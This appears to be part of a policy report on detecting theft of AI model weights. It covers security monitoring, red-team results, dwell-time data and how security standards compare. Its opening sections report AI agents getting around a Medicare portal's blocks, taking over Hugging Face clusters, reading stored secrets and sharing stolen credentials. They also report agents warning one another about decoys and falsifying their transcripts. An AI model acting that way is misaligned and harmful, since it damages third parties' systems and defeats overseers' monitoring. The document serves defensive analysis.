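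The Medicare case began earlier and took longer to discover. On June 18 an OpenAI agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines. A statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, blocked some of its requests, and the agent got around the restrictions. It read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names. The Australian government said the agent had not accessed individual medical data.

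OpenAI found the incident on August 11, during a review for unintended actions by its models. On September 10, it emailed the agency that runs the portal, using a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The agency took five more days to inform the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cybersecurity authority. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the Australian government too. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

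### Who noticed, and from which records

| Case | Time from first access to discovery | Who noticed | Record that could have revealed it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | About 19 months | Google, after learning of his startup | Uploads to personal accounts |
| Mythos Preview | At most 14 days | Journalists, as far as anyone has reported | Use of the model compared with assigned tests |
| Hugging Face | Days for the victim; 9 days for OpenAI | Hugging Face's own monitoring | Messages in the package store; agents' reasoning |
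| Medicare portal | 54 days | OpenAI, in a later review | Refused web requests followed by access another way |

In all four cases, detection depended on an outside party or a later review. Hugging Face handled the break-in well, but the company that ran the agents learned of it only after Hugging Face had made it public. These four cases can't give a general detection rate, because thefts that a developer stops at once seldom make the news.

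In at least three of the cases, the useful records already existed. Google had Ding's network history, and OpenAI had its agents' activity and several alerts. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that analyzing agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring" and that he didn't know why frontier developers failed to do it. Since a duty to keep logs would have changed little in these three cases, it would have helped more to require companies to review their logs on a schedule and to stop the activity when nobody can explain an alert.

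### When the user is an AI agent

Responders have less time to decide what to do when an AI agent misuses its access than when a person does. OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to the company's monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator access on several clusters in less than thirteen hours.

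OpenAI now aims to notify staff within thirty minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't show within another thirty minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. If staff had met both limits on July 19 and paused the right tests, the pause would have come more than an hour and a half before the agents read the secrets. This rule is easier to apply to agents than to people, because pausing an agent loses only computing time, while an employee suspended over every unexplained alert would soon resign.

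Investigators also need fast tools. Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

The large number of agents makes each one's behavior harder to interpret. METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 agents in the attack. The agents could post messages using only the permissions they needed to install software, so a permissions check would have found nothing wrong. Because many agents misbehaved in similar ways, comparing each agent only with others on the board would be less effective. But OpenAI had launched tens of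 thousands of agents in these experiments, and comparing all of them might still have singled out the 1,200.

A more basic problem with borrowed credentials is that logs may not show who used them. If hundreds of agents share a credential, the log identifies the credential but not the agent. The agents also found fourteen Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and passed them on, so an agent's login could look like a real user's. A developer can solve the problem of shared credentials by giving each run its own short-lived credential, linked to one task and one responsible employee. An inspector could verify this from the account records.

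Agents that search for credentials should be easy to catch with decoys, and OpenAI plans to add "deception-based tripwires". But the agents at Hugging Face warned newcomers away from information that they thought would disqualify them in the test. Agents that recognized a decoy could warn one another about it, so the developer should vary the decoys from run to run.

A developer can read an agent's reasoning and commands in full, which no employer can do with a person. But agents can alter these records. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful small falsifications, such as replacing the command the agent seemed to run with a different one. OpenAI maintains that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The difference between these accounts is another reason to send network and file-access records to a separate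 collector.

An agent's task also helps predict trouble. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The Medicare agent likewise went around a restriction after the portal refused its requests. A monitor could therefore watch agents more closely when they have worked for a long time without success, and raise an alert when one gets a file after several refusals. Agents also retry for harmless reasons, such as a broken link, so the alert should depend on how the agent finally got the file.

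Anthropic has been affected as well as OpenAI. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because a third party had misconfigured a test environment. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advises organizations to log agents' actions, set alerts for unauthorized behavior and keep a way to halt the agents.

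### Whether a rule for "persons" covers an agent

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the federal hacking statute, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. One difference is intent, because the statute punishes whoever "intentionally" gains unauthorized access. An appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction because he had meant his program to enter other people's computers, even if he had not meant to cause damage. OpenAI says it wanted its agents to stay inside the test environment. Prosecutors would have to prove otherwise, or show that some employee knew what the agents were doing and wanted it to happen.

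Australia has not settled the question either. Its task force will consider whether anyone committed a crime and whether existing law suits AI agents. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore describes access by AI models without human intervention as a new category of cyber risk and examines how criminal and privacy law may apply.

A license condition can avoid the problem because it doesn't have to require a guilty mind. It could define an access attempt as an act by a person or program and make the license holder responsible for every agent it runs. FRONTIER refers to "unauthorized modification or transfer" of weights without naming an actor, so it can reasonably cover an AI agent. The EU's Code of Practice is more explicit and treats theft or sabotage by a model as an insider threat. If a rule instead prohibited "any person" from copying weights, a developer could argue that it doesn't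 apply to copying by an agent.

### Watching the staff

Close monitoring is more justified at a frontier developer than in an ordinary office, because the developer can't undo a theft of its weights. Monitoring can also protect employees. If a checkpoint turns up outside the company, complete access records clear most of the people who never opened it.

One objection to this monitoring is privacy, because software that records screens and messages will also capture medical appointments, job searches and complaints about a manager. European data protection law requires employers to have a specific purpose and to collect no more than they need for it. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that national courts had not adequately protected an employee whose employer read his messages. It said courts should ask whether the employee had notice and whether a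 less intrusive method would have worked. German employees also elect works councils, which share in decisions about technology that can monitor staff.

American employers have more freedom to monitor staff, but New York requires written notice of electronic monitoring, and federal labor law restricts spying on union activity. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers from AI, but a system that tracks every document could identify them before a regulator reads their complaint.

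Developers can meet much of this objection by monitoring the weights more closely than the people. A record of who opened which checkpoint contains no private messages. They can limit screen recording to the machines that open the most sensitive weights and have employees do personal business on other devices. Before anyone searches an employee's wider activity, a lawyer outside the security team can check that an alert justifies it. Employees also need a way to contact the regulator without using company systems. A record of access to weights would not have caught Ding, who took documents, but a license meant to protect weights can leave design documents to the company's ordinary security.

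Researchers also object that they learn from one another's code and checkpoints, and that needing a task number and a second signature for every experiment would slow them down. Some would move to a company with fewer rules. They would have less reason to do so if the same license conditions applied to every large developer in the country, although they could still go abroad. Separating the most sensitive weights from research systems, as the draft SL5 standard proposes, would not affect most experiments, but the people who work on the best models would bear nearly all of the inconvenience.

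Suspicion may also fall on people because of where they were born. After Ding's conviction, managers might watch Chinese-born colleagues more closely than others with the same access. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a program against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022, after critics accused it of bias. Alerts based on what people do are fairer, and Google first noticed Ding because of an upload to a personal account. The same thresholds should apply to everyone who can open the weights, including executives. Bias can still enter when investigators choose which alerts to pursue, so they should record why they closed or continued each case, and someone outside the team should compare those decisions.

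## False alarms, missed intrusions and time to discovery

Complete logs help only if somebody can find the hostile entries in them. Those entries are so rare that most alerts from even a very accurate detector are false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses a medical test to explain the base-rate fallacy, which is the mistake of ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a test result. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 has a disease and that a test is right for 99 percent of the sick and 99 percent of the healthy. Out of a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of those test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

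The same arithmetic applies to intrusion detection. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

share of alarms that are real = *hd* ÷ [*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*]

Here *h* is the share of events that are hostile, *d* is the share of hostile events that the detector catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Suppose a training cluster records ten million events a day, ten of them hostile, and the detector catches 90 percent of the hostile ones. The table is based on an assumed 15 minutes of analyst time per alarm.

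| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share that are real | Analyst hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 252 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 100 | 9 | 8% | 27 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 10 | 9 | 47% | 5 |

With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector classifies 99.99 percent of events correctly, but the developer would still need 32 analysts working eight-hour shifts to check its alarms. Reducing the false-alarm rate would help far more than catching all ten hostile events instead of nine, which would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.9 to 1.0 percent.

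Axelsson's example was a small office network with a million records a day and two attempted intrusions, each leaving ten records. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion record, and 58 percent would be real if it caught 70 percent of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real. He believed that security staff would learn to ignore all alarms if only a low share were real, even when there were few enough to investigate. He also doubted that any detector could combine a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 with a detection rate above 50 to 70 percent. His inputs were assumptions from 1999, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the technology.

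Modern alert counts are close to the top row of the table. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) reports that an average organization gets about 450,000 alerts a year, or roughly 1,200 a day. The article draws on a report covering 25 million alerts and says nearly 1 percent of confirmed incidents began as alerts rated low-severity or informational. Its headline claim of one missed threat a week is less reliable, because the article calculates 1 percent of all alerts as 54 a year when it would be 4,500.

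A well-guarded cluster would probably have fewer than ten hostile events a day. If it had one intrusion in a year, and that intrusion left ten hostile events, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 in a million would raise about 3,650 false alarms and 9 true ones. Checking them would take about 900 hours, roughly half of one analyst's working year. A developer can easily afford that, but the analyst would have to take every alarm seriously while seeing about 400 false ones for each real one.

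One remedy is to monitor a smaller set of events more closely. If staff and programs read checkpoints 1,000 times a day, even a crude detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 raises only about one false alarm a day. This is another reason to keep the weights on a few systems.

A developer can also wait for a second signal, such as an unusual read followed by an unusual transfer. If the two signals were independent and each had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, both would occur by chance in only 1 of 100 million harmless cases. But if each caught 90 percent of thefts, requiring both would catch only 81 percent. In practice, the signals are rarely independent, because a deadline can cause both. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Waiting for more evidence, as the e-process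 for inference traffic does, reduces false alarms but gives a thief more time to copy.

### Intruders that defenders missed

An organization can't count the intruders it failed to notice, but a red team, a group that attacks with permission, can measure misses because it knows what it did and when. CISA runs these exercises and publishes some of the results without naming the organizations. In 2022 its team gained lasting access to a large critical infrastructure organization that CISA (2023) said had "a mature cyber posture", and moved between several distant sites.

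In early 2023 a CISA team imitating a foreign state attacked a large federal agency without warning its defenders. According to CISA (2024), the team entered through an unpatched web server and, separately, through a phishing email. The team took control of the agency's entire Windows network and then entered a partner organization. After five months the agency's security operations center still did not appear to be investigating, so the team told it about the intrusion.

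The agency did have evidence. Security software had quarantined several of the red team's tools, including the program delivered by the phishing email, but the staff's daily routine did not always include reviewing those alerts. System administrators had spent weeks looking into strange network traffic without telling the security operations center. The red team noticed the investigation and reinstalled its software under a different path, with a new outside server. The agency also kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days and moved other records into long-term storage before anyone had analyzed them.

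A fault in the red team's software caused it to send 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it. If the afternoon lasted five hours, the traffic averaged about 3.6 megabits per second. At that rate, an intruder could copy a one-terabyte set of model weights in about 26 days, well within the five months that the red team went undetected.

A later exercise, at a critical infrastructure organization that had asked for it, lasted about three months. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* reports that defenders found much of the CISA team's activity on their Linux servers, but only after CISA had reported the security hole its team had used. They discovered one compromised server because somebody was using a powerful key at unusual times and for unusually long sessions, which is evidence that baselines can work. They found far less of the activity on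 their Windows systems.

CISA then staged 13 events to provoke a response. In one, the team added new accounts to the most powerful group of administrators. The organization had an alert for this, but it was switched off. It worked after staff switched it on. In another test, the team used an administrator's account to run programs on several machines, and CISA identified no reaction.

The team also tried to send out one gigabyte of mock sensitive data. A proxy server, which relays traffic to the internet, probably blocked the first attempt. The team then succeeded by sending the data in 100-megabyte blocks. The organization did not cut off the compromised machine until hours later. The same delay might have been short enough to protect model weights behind a strict egress limit. At 10 megabits per second, a thief would get 22.5 gigabytes in five hours, or about 2 percent of a one-terabyte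 model.

Responses to an intrusion can vary widely, as CISA's most recent comparison shows. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* (Starks, August 2026) reported that the agency had tested two organizations. At the water organization, three employees clicked on malicious links, and each click led to a medium-severity alert. Staff isolated the three workstations after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (eWeek, 2026).

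At the government organization, the red team compromised four workstations and then reached every business system on its list. Paganini (2026) explains in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that the defenders had thousands of false alarms, many rated more severe than the alerts about the real intrusion. They reviewed some of the real alerts, couldn't work out who owned the affected system, and closed the alerts as false positives. The red team read the analysts' email to check whether anyone had noticed the intrusion.

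Crystal Morin, a strategist at the security company Sysdig, said in IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* that the difference "had nothing to do with tools or maturity". She credited the water organization's knowledge of what normal activity looked like and its method of sorting alerts. The two organizations differed in other ways too, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Despite the water organization's good detection, the team gained full control there as well, after CISA had the organization's staff run a malicious program on purpose so that the test could continue.

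These exercises can't give an average detection rate, because CISA publishes them for their lessons and the organizations aren't a random sample. None of the organizations was an AI developer. The exercises do show that an organization can collect the right alerts and still miss the intrusion. A license requiring only detection software would not prevent that failure.

### How long intruders stay

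Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes the best-known figures on dwell time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also 122 days for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false identities.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent in 2024. Another 34 percent learned from an outside party, according to a news summary on Fixed Intel. The rest probably include victims who learned from the attackers, for example through a ransom note. The median dwell time was 25 days for cases that outsiders reported and 9 days for cases that victims found, according to a summary on longform.social.

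Median dwell time has fallen from 146 days in 2015, but part of that decline may come from changes in the attackers. Ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand money, which ends the dwell time even if the victim's detection has not improved. Someone who steals model weights has good reason to stay hidden.

The figures also leave out the most skilled attackers, because Mandiant can measure only the intrusions that somebody discovers. These attackers often hide in network equipment, such as routers, that can't run ordinary monitoring software. Kutscher describes one malicious program, BRICKSTORM, that stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days, long after standard 90-day logs had expired. When the earliest evidence is gone, investigators may underestimate how long the intruder was there.

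A higher median time to discovery can be a sign of better detection. Mandiant attributes much of the latest increase to long-lasting intrusions that it investigated in 2025. If those intrusions had gone undetected, the median would have been lower.

### The race between detection and copying

A simple condition shows how quickly a developer has to cut off a thief. Let *D* be the time from the start of copying until an alert, and *R* the time from the alert until staff or software cut the connection. The thief sends data for *D* + *R* in total. At an outgoing rate *r*, this amounts to *r*(*D* + *R*). The theft fails if that is less than the size of the weights, *S*:

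*D* + *R* < *S* ÷ *r*

The right side is the copying time, so time to detect plus time to respond must be less than time to copy.

A thief who compresses a model to 500 gigabytes and sends it out at 100 megabits per second needs about 11 hours to copy it. If an alert comes after 6 hours and the response takes 3 more, the developer stops the transfer before it finishes, but the thief already has 81 percent of the file. If staff stop the transfer after 20 minutes, the time of the slowest response at the water organization, the thief gets 15 gigabytes, or 3 percent. If detection takes 14 days, Mandiant's median, it comes almost two weeks after the copying ends.

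A developer that expects to detect intruders no faster than this needs an egress limit low enough to make copying take at least as long. For the same 500 gigabytes, the limit would have to be about 3.3 megabits per second to make copying take 14 days, and 0.38 megabits per second to make it take the 122 days typical of espionage. The second limit is probably too low even for a cluster that sends out only logs and test results, so a developer that wants to stop spies has to detect them faster than most victims do.

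This comparison is somewhat pessimistic because dwell time starts when the intruder enters, while copying usually starts later. An intruder may spend weeks looking for the checkpoint store and getting permission to read it, and an alert during those weeks can prevent any copying. An insider who already has permission can start copying at once, so the developer does not get this extra time.

The condition also assumes that cutting the connection ends the theft. The red team at the federal agency came back through a new server, and a thief could do the same and resume copying where they left off. Staff therefore have to block the address and also find the machines and accounts the intruder controls. A partial copy might also have some value, so the developer should aim to finish responding well before the deadline.

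### Whether AI helps defenders or attackers more

AI could reduce the hours that analysts spend on false alarms, but it could also dismiss real ones. Suppose software reviews the 1,009 alarms in the first row of the table and dismisses 95 percent of the false alarms and one of the nine real ones. Analysts would then have 58 alarms to check, 8 of them real, and would need about 15 hours instead of 252.

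Analysts spend 68 percent of their day reacting to alerts and gathering data by hand, according to a report by the security vendor ExtraHop that IT Pro cites, so there is plenty of room for such savings. Hugging Face's use of AI to analyze its logs after the July break-in also suggests that AI can save time, though the time saved was the company's own estimate.

Many security teams have AI tools but have not made them part of their routine work. ITWeb's *From alert-driven SOCs to intelligence-driven security operations* reports on a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, with 444 qualified responses. Of these, 79 percent used AI or machine learning, but only 36 percent had built it into a defined workflow, and most used it without consistently checking its results. The survey measured adoption and did not measure time saved. The water organization's fast responses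 are better evidence of what shortens detection, and accounts of that exercise attribute them to well-tuned alerts and clear procedures rather than to AI.

Some criminals specialize in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group. *M-Trends 2026* reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, a change that has little to do with AI. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Defenders who treat the first alert as minor may therefore have no time to act before the second group arrives.

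Kutscher reports that attackers use AI. To avoid detection, some malicious programs query language models while they run, and one credential-stealing program looked for AI tools on the victim's machine and used them to search for files. But he says that most successful intrusions came from ordinary human and system failures, and he does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI".

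That judgment predates the break-in at Hugging Face, where AI agents gained control of several clusters in less than thirteen hours. A human team might have been as fast, so this one case doesn't show how much AI speeds up attacks in general. Still, it means a regulator should not base time limits on the pace of attacks in 2025. Lowering egress limits is safer than hoping AI will speed up defenders equally, because a faster break-in doesn't speed up the copying.

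### Measures that could go into a license

| Measure | How to obtain it | How a developer could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test attacks that staff stop | Unannounced tests during normal work | Preparing for known dates or methods |
| Time from start of copying to cutoff | Test theft of a dummy file as large as the weights | Adding staff on test days; reporting only the average |
| Coverage of records | Comparing every system that can reach the weights with those that send logs | Leaving systems off the list |
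| Number of alerts handled | The developer's own count | Closing alerts unread; counting one event several times |
| Dwell time in past incidents | Investigation reports | Not looking for old intrusions |

Detection testing is a good license condition if it measures how many attacks staff stop, not how many alerts software raises. Otherwise, a developer could set its software to flag everything and reach a detection rate of 100 percent without anyone noticing a theft. Tests run during normal work account for false alarms, because analysts have to find the test attack among them. Even a developer that stops every test attack needs at least 29 independent tests to show with 95 percent confidence that its true rate is above 90 percent.

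A regulator should change the testers and their methods from year to year. Defenders at the federal agency were used to catching internal red teams that relied on certain techniques, and CISA's new techniques got past nearly all their detection rules. Even with varied tests, the result applies to attackers about as capable as the testers, so a developer that stops every commercial red team may still miss a state's best operation.

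A license could base a time limit on the race condition. It could require *D* + *R* in every test theft to be at most a quarter of the time that copying would take at the highest rate the gateways allow. For weights that compress to 500 gigabytes and an egress limit of 10 megabits per second, *D* + *R* could be at most about 28 hours. The condition should apply to the slowest response, since a thief will choose a night or a holiday. The developer could meet it with a faster security team or a lower egress limit.

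Coverage of records is the easiest of these measures to check. The target should be 100 percent of the systems that can reach the weights. An inspector can test the developer's list by searching the network for systems missing from it. Full coverage doesn't show that anyone reads the records, so a license would need to require the tests as well.

The number of alerts handled should not be a license condition. ITWeb notes that most security operations centers still judge their success by counting incidents, but a high count may only mean that the detector is poor. In CISA's August exercise, the government organization closed a real alert by mistake and could have counted it as handled. Automatic tools can make similar mistakes. The Hacker News reports that investigators scanned the memory of machines behind 82,000 alerts and found 2,600 active infections. The security software had already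 marked 51 percent of the infected machines as "mitigated". A regulator could instead have someone reinvestigate a sample of closed alerts.

A limit on dwell time would also be a mistake, because a developer would meet it by never looking for intrusions and break it by discovering one that was a year old. The license could instead require the developer to report the dwell time of each intrusion it finds, with no penalty for a long one, so that the regulator can learn which records would have revealed the intruder sooner.

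## How existing cybersecurity standards compare

Existing security standards already contain, in some form, most of the detection duties a regulator would need. But many of the relevant clauses are optional, and others let the company choose which systems they apply to.

### Who decides what an assessor checks

The largest catalog of controls is SP 800-53, which NIST writes for US federal agencies and which many companies also use. Control SI-4, for example, covers system monitoring, and its enhancement SI-4(18) adds searching outgoing traffic for covert exfiltration. Nobody implements the whole catalog. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* selects three sets of security controls from it, one each for systems whose compromise would have a low, moderate or high impact. The High baseline has 370 controls, according to myctrl.tools' listing, *NIST SP 800-53 Revision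 5*.

Many controls contain blanks, called parameters, for the organization to fill in. AC-2(12) requires an organization to monitor accounts for atypical use, but the organization defines "atypical". Assessors then test the controls, and a senior official decides whether the agency may operate the system.

FedRAMP applies the same catalog to cloud services that agencies buy. Independent assessors test each service every year. ATO Pathways' *FedRAMP Rev 5 High Baseline* lists 410 controls, 40 more than NIST's High baseline, and several of the additions concern outgoing data. However, an authorization covers only the service that the government uses. A developer could get its chatbot authorized even if no assessor had examined the cluster that trained the model.

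SP 800-171 applies to companies that hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government information below the level of a state secret. Agencies impose it through contracts, as NIST explains. SP 800-172 adds requirements for withstanding more capable attackers. The Defense Department checks both through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program:

- Level 1 covers basic protections, which companies assess themselves.
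- Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Depending on the contract, the company assesses itself or hires an accredited assessor.
- Level 3 adds 24 requirements from SP 800-172, and government assessors check them every three years.

The CMMC rule uses the second revision of SP 800-171, although NIST has published a third. Weights that a developer trained for its own business are not normally controlled unclassified information, so a legislator who wanted to use CMMC would have to extend the rule to cover such weights.

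A company can have its system for managing security certified against ISO/IEC 27001:2022. The company sets the scope, assesses its own risks and chooses its controls. An annex lists 93 controls, and the company can leave out any of them if it gives a reason. An accredited auditor checks the company's documents and then its practices, returns every year, and repeats the full audit after three years.

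For a SOC 2 report, a company describes its system and controls, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on whether those controls meet criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

Under ISO 27001 and SOC 2, auditors assess a process that the company largely defines itself, which makes sense for standards that have to suit both a payroll firm and a hospital. But an auditor can correctly approve a company that doesn't monitor its training cluster if the company left the cluster out of the audit's scope.

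### Eight needs compared

In the table, "required" means every organization assessed at that level must meet the clause. "Optional" means the standard contains a relevant clause but lets the organization leave it out or meet it another way. "Absent" means no clause addresses the need. The last two columns cover NIST's high-performance computing guidance and the draft SL5 standard.

| Need | SP 800-53 High | FedRAMP High | CMMC level 3 | ISO 27001 | SOC 2 | SP 800-234 (2025 draft) | SL5 draft |
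|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central logging | Required: AU-12(1) | Required: AU-12(1), AU-6(4) | Required: 3.3.1, 3.3.5 | Optional: A.8.15 | Optional: CC7.2 | Optional: AU-4 | Absent |
| Monitoring inside the network | Required: SI-4, SC-7 | Required: SI-4(11), SI-4(18) | Required: 3.13.1, 3.14.6 | Optional: A.8.16 | Required: CC7.2 | Required: SI-4, SC-7 | Optional: SI-4 |
| Egress limits on weights | Optional: SC-7(10) | Required: SC-7(10), but with no set rate | Absent | Optional: A.8.12 | Absent | Optional: SC-7(10) | Required: SC-7(10) |
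| Insider monitoring | Required: AC-2(12) | Required: AC-2(12) | Required: 3.14.7 | Optional: A.8.16 | Optional: CC7.2 | Optional: AC-2(12) | Required: PM-12 |
| Round-the-clock staffing | Optional: IR-4(14) | Optional: IR-4(14) | Required: 3.6.1e | Absent | Absent | Optional: IR-4(14) | Absent |
| Decoys and threat hunting | Optional: SC-26, RA-10 | Optional: SC-26, RA-10 | Hunting required: 3.11.2e; decoys optional: 3.13.3e | Absent | Absent | Optional: SC-26, RA-10 | Absent |
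| Firmware and accelerator network | Firmware required: SI-7; network absent | Firmware required: SI-7; network absent | Critical software required: 3.14.1e; network absent | Optional: A.8.9 | Optional: CC7.1 | Firmware required: SI-7; network absent | Firmware required: SI-7(9), SI-7(10); network monitoring absent |
| Adversarial testing of detection | Optional: SI-4(9), CA-8(2) | Required: CA-8(2), SC-7(10) | Penetration tests required: 3.12.1e | Absent | Optional: CC4.1 | Optional: SI-4(9), CA-8(2) | Required for exfiltration: SC-7(10) |

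The government standards cover logging and network monitoring well. At the High baseline, AU-12(1) requires a single time-ordered trail of records from across the system, and AU-9(2) requires a copy on physically separate equipment. CM-12 requires an organization to document where specified information is stored and who can access it. Applying CM-12 to every copy of the weights produces the register that an investigator needs to trace a checkpoint.

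Several of the most useful measures are optional. NIST's catalog includes decoys (SC-26), a security operations center (IR-4(14)), tests of the monitoring tools (SI-4(9)), approval by two people (AC-3(2)), and threat hunting (RA-10), which is a search for intruders that no alert has revealed. None of the baselines in NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems* requires these measures.

CMMC level 3 is stricter on staffing. The Defense Department's version of requirement 3.6.1e calls for a security operations center around the clock, though staff may be remote or on call. The standard's main weakness is egress. A company must control who can send protected information and where it can go, but the standard does not limit the volume.

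FedRAMP High requires organizations to "prevent the exfiltration of information" under SC-7(10). An assessor cannot confirm that a company has prevented every theft, but can check the exfiltration tests that the same control requires. FedRAMP's red-team exercises under CA-8(2) are also useful, though the control does not set a deadline for defenders to detect the red team.

None of the standards requires monitoring of traffic on the accelerator network. Their broad monitoring clauses could cover it, but an assessor would have no specific reason to ask how an RDMA transfer appears in the logs. They also set no time limit for stopping a test theft. Only the SL5 draft links permitted egress to the size of the file the developer is protecting.

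### Guidance for supercomputers

A training cluster resembles a scientific supercomputer more than an office network, so NIST's guidance for supercomputers might be a good starting point. *High-Performance Computing Security* (NIST SP 800-223, 2024) divides a supercomputer into zones for access, management, computing and data storage. The management zone stores logs from the whole system and alerts administrators to problems.

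Like the research on training clusters, SP 800-223 treats accelerators and fast networks as hard to monitor. It also notes that, depending on the configuration, administrator rights on one computing machine may amount to administrator rights on all of them, and that file systems can be too large for investigators to copy in full after a break-in. NIST adds that users may value security only as long as it does not noticeably slow their research.

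SP 800-223 describes threats, and SP 800-234 adapts controls from the main catalog to address them. SP 800-234 is an overlay, which NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as a full set of controls and guidance made by tailoring a baseline. NIST released the final version of SP 800-234 on May 4, 2026. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), from NIST, other agencies, national laboratories and universities, built it on the Moderate baseline and tailored 60 controls. They name AI training as one of its uses.

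The Moderate baseline is a low starting point for protecting a frontier model from a foreign state. It does not include AC-2(12), so an organization can follow the overlay without monitoring accounts for atypical use. It also omits penetration testing, which only the High baseline requires.

Some of the tailoring in the public draft of NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) suits science better than model weights. The draft gives the highest priority to logging in the management zone, followed by the access zone, with storage and computing last. Storage and computing logs are huge and collecting them can slow the machine, so this order is reasonable for a university. But a developer's checkpoints are in storage, and its accelerators hold the weights in memory. A developer that followed this order would have better records of administrators' actions than of who read the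 weights.

The draft's advice on backups shows the same difference. It says that intermediate results change often and "have little innate value". That is usually true of a weather simulation but not of a training run, whose intermediate results are checkpoints.

Other parts of the draft would help an intruder who had already entered the system:

- Once a user has logged in with two forms of identification, connections between machines under the same identity may not need a second check.
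- Encrypting internal traffic may not be practical.
- Keeping a list of approved programs may be impractical where users write their own software.
- For large data flows, security tools may inspect a copy of the traffic while the original continues without delay.

Inspecting a copy can still raise an alert, but without automatic blocking the alert could easily come too late.

The draft also has useful advice for a license. It warns that machines without disks lose their logs if the central logging service fails. It recommends separate network paths for users and administrators, and asks operators to clear an accelerator's memory before another user gets it. It recommends assessors who know high-performance computing, since one used to office networks might see security software on every host and not realize that most of the data bypasses it.

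### RAND's measures by level

RAND's security levels are more specific about model weights than the general standards, and RAND adds detection measures as the expected attacker becomes stronger. The levels are not in the table because RAND's lists have no clause numbers.

The sequence starts at SL2, where developers move all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems. At SL3, they also frequently compare machines with a gold image.

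SL4 assumes that a state may take control of ordinary servers, so hardware has to protect the monitoring logs and limit outgoing bandwidth. SL4 also includes automatic detection of anomalies in the logs, a record of physical access and a rule that only approved programs can run.

At SL5, most of the new protection comes from isolation. RAND recommends work toward completely isolated networks for training and research, and toward special hardware that lets people use a model without exposing its weights. This makes sense against attackers whose methods are years ahead of public knowledge, because a detector is unlikely to recognize those methods. Isolation also makes detection easier, since any unexpected outside connection is suspicious.

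RAND also recommends insider-threat programs and outside red teams that realistically imitate the attackers a developer faces. Its security levels would be more useful to a regulator if they included measurable targets, such as how quickly staff must stop a simulated theft.

### The draft standard for SL5

In March 2026 the SL5 task force turned part of RAND's top security level, SL5, into numbered controls. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft, version 0.1, as an overlay on SP 800-53. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and activate it within six months of deciding to.

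The draft places the most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. That network contains "Weight Enclaves", smaller isolated areas for systems that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave must be in a single facility. Hardware limits how much data can leave it, and staff must use encrypted physical media to move anything over the limit. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this design could rule out training one model across several sites.

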